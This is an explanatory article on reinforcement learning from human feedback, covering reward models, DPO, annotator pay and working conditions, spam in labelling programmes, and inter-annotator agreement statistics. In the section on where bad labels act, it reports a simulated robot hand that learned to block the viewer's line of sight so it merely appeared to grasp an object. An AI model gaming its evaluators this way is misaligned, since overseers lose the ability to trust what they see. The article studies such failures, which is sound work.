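# Cheap and unverified human feedback in RLHF: how annotation quality affects model behaviour

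## How people's ratings become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. After its initial training on internet text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with calendar facts and scraps of websites. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences.

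The judgements come from annotators, people a company pays or invites to compare a model's answers. Many work fast, and often nobody checks their judgements. How much harm a careless judgement does depends on how the company uses it to train the model.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software to play Atari games using people's choices between stretches of play. OpenAI later used the same idea to train InstructGPT to follow written instructions, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, slightly changed. The approach is useful because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Handwritten formulas tend to go wrong even in simple settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human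 Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites game-playing programs that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points.

### One prompt, from annotator to model

Before people compare answers, developers teach the model the question-and-answer format by training it to imitate good examples. For InstructGPT, these examples covered about 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training build on the resulting model.

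One of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can produce two different answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer says that the pumpkin will burst, and the other says that too many factors are involved to tell. An annotator reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. The label shows only which of the two answers the annotator preferred. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, or both right.

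OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts. Training a model takes far more judgements than any team can supply, so developers fit a reward model, which learns from the labels to score any answer and then stands in for the annotators. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

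To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The left-hand side is the chance that an annotator picks *y*₁. This is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if *y*₁ scores one point higher, and 95% if it scores three points higher. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

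The formula allows for human error by always giving the worse answer some chance of being chosen, but that chance depends on how close the two answers are in quality. It has no term for an annotator who clicks without reading and so gets easy pairs wrong as often as hard ones.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the collected labels look as probable as possible. For each pair, with *y*<sub>w</sub> for the chosen answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, the training program computes a loss and tries to make it smaller:

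$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the chosen answer already scores two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the adjustment is about seven times as strong. The adjustment is equally strong whether the surprising label is a useful correction or a misclick, so a wrong label on an easy pair has a large effect on the scores.

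Next comes the reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

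The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy π writes to prompts from the set *D*. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for possible answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained only on labels for answers of a certain sort, and its scores are a poor guide to the quality of other answers. Without the penalty, language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

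A smaller β also makes errors in the scores matter more. In theory, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times *e* to the power of *r*/β. If the evasive pumpkin answer wrongly scores one point above the plain one, its odds relative to the plain answer rise about sevenfold when β is 0.5 and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.1. Faulty labels that might go unnoticed with a large β can therefore dominate the result with a small one.

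### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. In the theoretical optimum, an answer's score and its change in probability determine each other, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That means one can read a score off the policy itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

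The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term, which is the same for both answers, drops out. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This kind of training, known as DPO, makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting policy. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the other way round, including many of the mislabelled ones. DPO is simpler to run than the full procedure and needs less compute, and developers of openly available models began adopting it in late 2023. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, though, and it has no separate reward model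 that someone could test before the labels affect the policy.

### Where a bad label can act

A bad label has its first effect when developers fit the reward model. If an annotator picks the evasive pumpkin answer by mistake, the reward model learns to score that answer and similar ones slightly higher. One such label among tens of thousands hardly matters, but a few thousand that all favour evasive answers train the reward model to favour them too.

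Training the policy against the reward model can then make the error much larger, because the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that no annotator has seen. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked to them like grasping. More care would hardly have helped the annotators, since the picture lacked the information they needed.

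Human ratings are used last in evaluating the finished model, which should catch faults that ratings introduced during training. InstructGPT's main test asked the same team of contractors that had supplied the training labels which answers they preferred. They chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. To check whether the model had just learned these contractors' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had produced no training data, and they Favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the quirks of individual annotators, but weak evidence against a fault that most people share, such as a liking for long or confident answers, which would raise both results alike. Casper and colleagues note more generally that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test,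 so the two tend to fail together.

Ratings are safer to rely on when the question is narrower. For example, OpenAI's contractors also checked whether answers to tasks such as summarising contained information missing from the source text, a judgement that an annotator can verify against that text. They found such information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

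Random label noise consists of errors that fall on either answer by chance, so over many labels they largely cancel out. Shared bias is an error that many annotators make in the same direction. Collecting more labels from the same annotators won't reveal it, just as weighing more apples on a scale that reads 20 grams heavy won't reveal the fault. Broadly, random noise in RLHF weakens the training signal, while shared bias trains the model to reproduce the annotators' error.

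The pumpkin prompt is a case of the latter. InstructGPT actually answered that nobody could accurately predict what would happen, then listed factors such as the size, weight and density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the annotators may have come to favour hedging in general, which the reward model then learned. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the annotators followed their instructions, and ratings from more annotators with the same instructions would only have confirmed the mistake.

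Not every disagreement between annotators is an error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it is reasonable to treat disagreement as mostly random only if annotators understand the question in the same way, hold views that last beyond the moment, and are given a task that records those views without distorting them. Comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet these conditions. A question about which answer is more "helpful" may not, since one annotator can take the word to mean informative, another comforting, and another practical. Averaging their labels then gives a score for a mixture of these qualities, which none of them was asked to judge.

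### What "cheap" and "unverified" cover

A label is cheap if little time or money goes into it, and unverified if nobody checks it against a second opinion or a known answer. Companies often pay annotators per example, and Casper and colleagues note that this rewards cutting corners. Careful projects also produce unverified labels. OpenAI screened and trained its InstructGPT contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room, but collected only one label for most comparisons "for cost reasons". With only one label per comparison, there is no way to tell a mistake from a considered choice.

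Clicks from users cost even less. Chatbots let users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or show them two answers and ask which is better. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT whose answers are so similar in content that a user has little basis for choosing between them. Developers may use these clicks for training or only to compare models, depending on the product.

Labels can also come from an LLM judge, a language model that makes the comparisons in place of a person. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, says on its page for the chapter on synthetic data that AI labels tend to have less noise but more bias than human ones. Low disagreement therefore doesn't prove that labels are good, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time is also consistent.

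A labelling project can be expensive even when each label is cheap. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with deliveries spread over roughly six weeks. He expects buyers to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality, so some buyers do check the data, at least in bulk.

### Where preference labels still matter in 2026

Preference labels no longer dominate post-training as they did in 2022. Much reinforcement learning now uses rewards that a program can verify, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. Developers typically combine the two. In 2024, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, in a short stage, on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. For its R1 model, by contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek put most of the effort into checkable reasoning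 problems and added reward models for general preferences in a final round.

Preference labels are still used for the parts of a chatbot's behaviour that can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Other examples are how warmly to answer someone who is panicking about a presentation, which requests to refuse and how, and whether an answer on a political question is even-handed. Ghafouri and colleagues include harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support among the matters on which annotators may have no settled view to report. People's judgements, or imitations of them, therefore still decide the tasks where wrong labels are hardest to catch, while automatic checks have taken over many of the tasks where they were easiest to catch.

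Language models now make many of those judgements. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, dates the change to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, which made synthetic data reliable enough to use, as well as fast and cheap. In one common technique, a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and an LLM judge applies it. Lambert gives an example for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The judge can check that an answer names exactly five by counting, but whether it "conveys a sense of intrigue", another item on the list, is still a matter of preference.

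People outside the AI companies don't know how much of the latest models' preference data comes from humans rather than AI. No developer of an open model has published its complete human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections of human preferences are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets.

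## Reports from inside annotation work: pay, time limits and spam

AI companies publish little about how they collect preference labels. Most of what outsiders know comes from annotators who talk to journalists or unions, and from a few leaked documents. These accounts describe hurried and often badly paid work, but give much less information about how many of the labels are wrong.

### Google's Bard raters

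Google launched the chatbot Bard in 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, drew on accounts from six contract workers and on documents that set out their tasks. Thousands of people rated answers for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. The six workers described judging answers on medication doses and state laws without expertise in either, and the documents gave deadlines as short as three minutes. Some of the work was preference labelling, and one rater had to compare the helpfulness and relevance of two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care.

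In its guidelines, Google asked raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. It told them they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. A sample answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google classed the mistake as minor. Treating a factual error as minor is defensible when the question is who Jackson was, but harder to defend when the question is the right dose of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, another topic in the instructions.

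The instruction that lets small factual errors pass may matter more than the deadline. Tired raters' mistakes are largely random, but this instruction applies to every rater and can create a shared bias. OpenAI's instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty also applies to every rater.

Google replied that some of the raters may have been assessing tone or presentation, not accuracy, and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". That doesn't rule out RLHF, in which ratings normally affect the model indirectly, through a reward model. Google may instead have used the ratings only to compare versions of Bard. Nobody had told the raters where their feedback went, so they couldn't tell how it was used.

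### Spam in a programme for experts

Scale AI is one of the largest companies selling annotation work to AI developers. In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to supply Google with work by specialists. Landymore, summarising *Inc.*'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, writes that between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded the programme with what Scale's staff called spam, meaning gibberish, wrong information and text generated with GPT models.

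Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers were still paid, and that some Scale had caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that nobody verified the degrees clients asked for, and that there were too few staff to track down the spammers. The manager said Scale once assigned "800 spammers" to the team.

Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before customers received anything. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contractors submitted and how supervisors tried to stop the spam, but not how much of it remained in the data Google received. *Inc.* wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether Google's data had been harmed, in a passage reproduced in ArnoldIT's blog commentary *AI Management* (2025).

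Different kinds of spam would also do different damage. A reviewer can spot gibberish quickly, and random clicks on preference pairs mostly add noise. Fluent chatbot text is harder to catch, and the errors that get through tend to lean in the same direction because the text repeats the patterns of the chatbot that wrote it.

### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in September 2025, covers more employers. AWU-CWA is a union for staff and contractors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists support for worker organisations among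 its aims. The sample also mixes chatbot raters with search raters, writers and other data workers. The report's percentages are therefore poor estimates for annotators in general, but the workers' descriptions of how their jobs work are useful.

The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Only 30% of respondents said they were paid while waiting for tasks. About seven in ten had to meet an "average estimated time" per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, one of Google's contractors, described being paid for only five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Under a rule like this, an hourly wage works much like pay per task, and workers who take longer to be careful earn less per hour.

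In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46% of respondents said they were given tasks without adequate training several times a week or more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that 87% regularly get such tasks, but this seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never". A policy change at Google may have made the problem worse. Raters could at first skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

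Employers check some of this work. A Telus worker reported weekly quality-control tasks, and a worker at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, had to reach 97% accuracy. But checks can also introduce errors. A business specialist who used to work on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, had a response marked down by a reviewer who didn't specialise in business. The worker said managers often preferred to tell people to raise their average by doing more tasks than to handle an appeal properly.

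### The move to better-paid specialists

In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 annotators, about a third of its annotation team, and said it was turning to specialists, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. By then, Scale's platform Outlier was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology or coding in Spanish, according to AFP's report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). A year later, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported top rates of $150 an hour or more for professionals such as lawyers, bankers and programmers.

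Mercor, one of the main recruiters, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star. That averages roughly $130 each, less than the top rate for one hour, so few people can be earning that rate full-time.

These professionals rate answers, write prompts, and write the criteria in grading rubrics. A wrong criterion is more serious than a wrong preference label because a judge applies it to every answer it grades.

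Poorly paid annotation has continued alongside this. Dawn quotes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Qualifications don't guarantee steady work. Shortly before xAI's cuts, Google let go of over 200 contractors, many of them "super raters", a role that required a master's degree or a PhD. Later trials test whether experts produce better labels.

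### Does low pay cause bad labels?

No outsider has traced a fault in a named model to a specific batch of labels. That would require the labels, a record of who made them and under what conditions, and a version of the model trained without them. Only the companies could have all three. The closest substitute is a set of experiments in which researchers set crowdworkers' pay and knew the right answers. These experiments used tasks such as proofreading and sorting images, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

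In the best-known result, from 2009, Mason and Watts varied pay on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and found that better-paid workers completed more tasks but did them no better. Mason and Watts suggested that higher pay also raised workers' idea of what their work was worth, so they felt no more motivated than the others. Quality did depend on how workers earned their money, for example by filling a quota.

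In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that whether extra pay improves work depends on the task. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base rate of 50 cents to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 spelling errors. Workers who were told they would get an extra dollar however they performed found 1.3 more errors on average. Those who would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found also found 1.3 more, at a lower cost ($0.97 per worker instead of $1.50). In a further experiment, higher pay also helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures.

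Bonuses made no difference, however, when workers transcribed heavily accented speech. Workers got about 75% of the words right with or without them, and those who took longer did no better. Ho and colleagues concluded that incentives help when extra effort improves the work, but do little when ability is the limit. They attributed the earlier null results partly to easy tasks, which people did well even for low pay, and partly to instructions that had already made clear what the researchers expected.

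The later *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* also links higher pay to better work mainly where someone can check whether the result is correct. Very high pay may even backfire. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), one respondent said that people rush through unusually well-paid tasks to finish as many as possible before others take them.

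Preference labelling probably includes both sorts of task. Finding a contradiction in a long answer resembles proofreading, so better pay could help. Judging whether a drug dose is safe is more like the accented speech task, where an annotator without the necessary knowledge will fail at any wage. An accuracy bonus also requires a standard to measure accuracy against, which many preference pairs lack. A company could instead reward agreement with other annotators, but that would also reward any bias they share.

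### Instructions, deadlines and checks

The same experiments help separate low pay from conditions that often accompany it. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, varied instructions and pay independently. They asked 307 people to sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in. Some participants read only that entrances must be accessible without another person's help. Others got specific rules, such as that a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres is acceptable and that a ramp needs a handrail. Some in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

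| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Specific rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus (all instructions) | 78.2% |
| Bonus (all instructions) | 80.1% |

Specific rules raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points and the bonus by about 2. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the rules, because one of the researchers used them to decide which answers were correct, so a participant who reasonably judged a ramp without a handrail to be usable was counted as wrong. The clearest finding is that people with vague instructions apply their own definitions. Annotators who have to choose the more "helpful" answer are in much the same position, except that there may be no agreed rule to give them.

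The evidence on deadlines is less direct. In the proofreading task, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, though careful people may have chosen to take longer. Laux and colleagues found that participants with a bonus spent 27% longer on each image. If greater care takes more time, raising pay will achieve little under a three-minute limit. Later experiments test this more directly by putting evaluators under time pressure.

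In a variation of their experiment, Ho and colleagues told some of the proofreaders that they would get the base payment if they found at least one error. This guarantee removed the usual fear that a client might reject poor work and refuse to pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it, a loss slightly larger than the gain from an extra dollar in the main comparison. The mere possibility of a check therefore seems to improve work, and a platform that still pays spammers loses that effect.

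### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Some annotators have also handed their tasks to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and recorded whether workers typed or pasted their text. They estimated that 33–46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model. The sample is small, but the classifier correctly labelled all five summaries typed without pasting as human, which suggests few false alarms. Workers earned about $15 an hour, more than is usual on the platform, but this didn't prevent the practice.

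A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated a similar rate of language model use, about a third, among workers on Prolific, a platform that researchers use to recruit participants. Asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing them the abstract as an image, which prevents copying, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. When asked afterwards, only 11 of 31 workers with strong signs of chatbot use, such as an impossibly fast summary, admitted it.

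Automatic detection was unreliable as well. Veselovsky and colleagues generated ten summaries with ChatGPT, and GPTZero recognised only six of them. GPTZero is a detector of the same general type as ZeroGPT, which Scale's supervisors used against spam. The researchers' own classifier did much better because they had trained it on this one task. A preference label would give any detector far less evidence, since it is a single click with no wording to examine.

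Chatbot use doesn't necessarily make individual contributions worse. In the follow-up, the summaries that the classifier attributed to language models kept 40% of the keywords for essential information, compared with 31% for human ones, but they were much more alike. If annotators used chatbots to choose between answers, a company might see fewer careless mistakes and higher agreement while collecting the same model's biases from many annotators.

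These were writing tasks, and both estimates date from mid-2023, so they don't measure how many preference labels come from chatbots today. At least one rater has reported the practice in rating work. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI models for GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that management told raters who didn't know something to ask Google's own model, Gemini, and move on within five minutes. A factual error that Gemini makes consistently could then pass unnoticed into the ratings meant to correct it.

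## Agreement statistics: how often annotators differ

Most preference pairs have no known right answer, so researchers usually check labels by asking several people to judge the same pair and counting how often they agree. The agreement rate gives some idea of how noisy a dataset is, but it also depends on how hard the pairs are and how the calculation handles ties and chance agreement.

### Raw agreement and kappa

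Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It makes careless work look better than it is, because two people who toss coins to choose between two answers still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 63% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. Chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26.

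Kappa also gives an error rate under stronger assumptions: that every pair has a right answer, and that both annotators miss it independently with the same probability *e*. In that case κ = (1 − 2*e*)², so a kappa of 0.26 means each annotator is wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher than the formula gives.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four LLM judges checked whether legal answers were supported by the source documents. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of the labels were "fully supported", so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and kappa is below 0.4.

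The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students re-annotate 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. The students could choose either answer or "no preference". Both students made the same choice on 59% of pairs, but agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer.

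### Figures from the early projects

The first agreement figures for language models come from OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Annotators hired through Scale AI picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The texts were attempts to continue a story cheerfully or to summarise a Reddit post. On both tasks, two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

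The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often researchers agreed with the hired annotators. The main text reports 38% for stories and 46% for summaries. An appendix table instead lists those figures as agreement between pairs of hired annotators, and puts agreement between a researcher and an annotator at 44% for stories and 38% for summaries. By either set of figures, researchers agreed with annotators much less often than with each other, so the subjectivity of the task can't fully explain the disagreement.

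*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI then managed its annotators more closely. New annotators practised on shared examples, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with its researchers often enough. When choosing between two summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. The 77% is partly a result of selecting annotators who agreed with the researchers.

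Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. The higher agreement on discussed comparisons suggests that many disagreements arose because one researcher had missed something, although people may also give way in a discussion.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement, but OpenAI had designed it mainly to find people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful text.

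*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. Anthropic chose the crowdworkers for their writing quality and did not filter them by agreement. The reward model's accuracy was also several percentage points lower on these comparisons than on the full test set, so the sample may have been unrepresentative.

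Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

| Who judged the same items | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: two OpenAI researchers, four summaries | 61% | 0.48 |
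| 2019: OpenAI researcher and annotator, four summaries | 38% or 46% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| 2020: two OpenAI researchers, two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020: OpenAI researcher and annotator, two summaries | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2022: two InstructGPT training annotators | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| 2022: two unscreened InstructGPT annotators | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| 2022: Anthropic researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 0.26 |
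| 2023: two Safe RLHF crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The kappas are calculated on the assumption that annotators choose each option equally often. Each project used different prompts and models, and easier pairs alone would raise agreement, so the table isn't a ranking of the companies' annotators.

### Datasets with several labels per pair

OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons, so its agreement figures come from small samples that more than one annotator labelled. Two later public datasets contain several people's judgements of every pair.

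MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four labels come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Annotators could say that one answer was clearly or slightly better, or call a tie. They called a tie about a quarter of the time.

About 1,000 annotators hired through Scale AI rated the helpfulness of answers for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 on a five-point scale. Each prompt had two answers, and three to five annotators scored both. The difference between an annotator's two scores shows which answer they preferred.

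For graded judgements like these, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The quadratic version squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for preferences in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. On 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a clear preference.

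*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports much better agreement. Its weighted kappa for helpfulness scores starts at 0.465, rises to 0.706 after improvements to the annotation process, and ends at 0.791. Some of this gain is probably real, because Nvidia and Scale clarified the guidelines on difficult cases, such as how to score an answer when the prompt is unclear. But they also kept only the three closest ratings when an answer had more, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and finally dropped the answers that annotators still disputed most. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. Zhang and colleagues put the disputed pairs back in and measured agreement on preferences instead of on scores for single answers, which helps explain their lower figure.

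Filtering out pairs with high disagreement can raise kappa a great deal without making any individual judgement more accurate. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs on which their students differed most and left the remaining labels unchanged. The weighted kappa for graded preferences rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

Researchers can also use MultiPref to check whether experts and crowdworkers choose the same winners. Its creators had assumed that annotators within each group don't vary, but *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

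Each group had only two people, so a disagreement within a group left no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group picked a winner while the other called a tie.

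The reversal rate for the whole dataset depends on how split groups are counted. If a split counts as a tie, the rate is 2.5%, because the same 265 or so reversals are divided by all 10,461 comparisons. If the first answer wins whenever at least one member of a group chose it, the rate is 29.8%. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because unanimous comparisons tend to be easier, but this holds only if split groups really favour one answer and two labels are too few to show it.

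Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, by comparing labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from experts they had recruited. On 246 items on which each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose different winners on 8.5%.

An earlier study, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), used in-house annotators with several rounds of training as the experts and compared them with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers, marking the first answer as better, the same or worse. They agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. Excluding "same" verdicts, the figures were 77% and 6.5%.

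In all three comparisons, groups disagreed more often about whether there was a winner than about which answer had won. These disagreements affect training differently because developers often leave out ties. Anthropic, for instance, dropped every comparison on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. When ties are left out, a disagreement about whether there was a winner may only determine whether the pair is used, while reversing the winner trains the reward model to favour the other answer.

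### Why errors can cancel in a ranking but stay in the training data

Jha also ranked the six models that had written MultiPref's answers by win rate, using the experts' labels and then the crowdworkers'. Both sets of labels gave the same order. The order of the six models in MT-Bench also stayed the same when Jha switched between its two groups.

With only six models, this is weak evidence that it hardly matters whom a developer hires. Switching groups changed the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha put their chance of swapping places at 38%. By repeatedly redrawing the sample of comparisons, Jha estimated a 28% chance that at least one of the six would change places.

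Larger rankings leave less space between models. Jha calculated that if models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for twenty. This extrapolates from only six models and assumes that their win rates shift independently. But models on many real leaderboards are bunched more closely, which would make changes more likely.

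Even a perfectly stable ranking of models would be weak evidence that the labels are fit for training. A win rate is an average, so a label that wrongly favours a model on one prompt can offset one that wrongly counts against it on another. A reward model learns from the content of each pair, so both errors can still affect what it learns.

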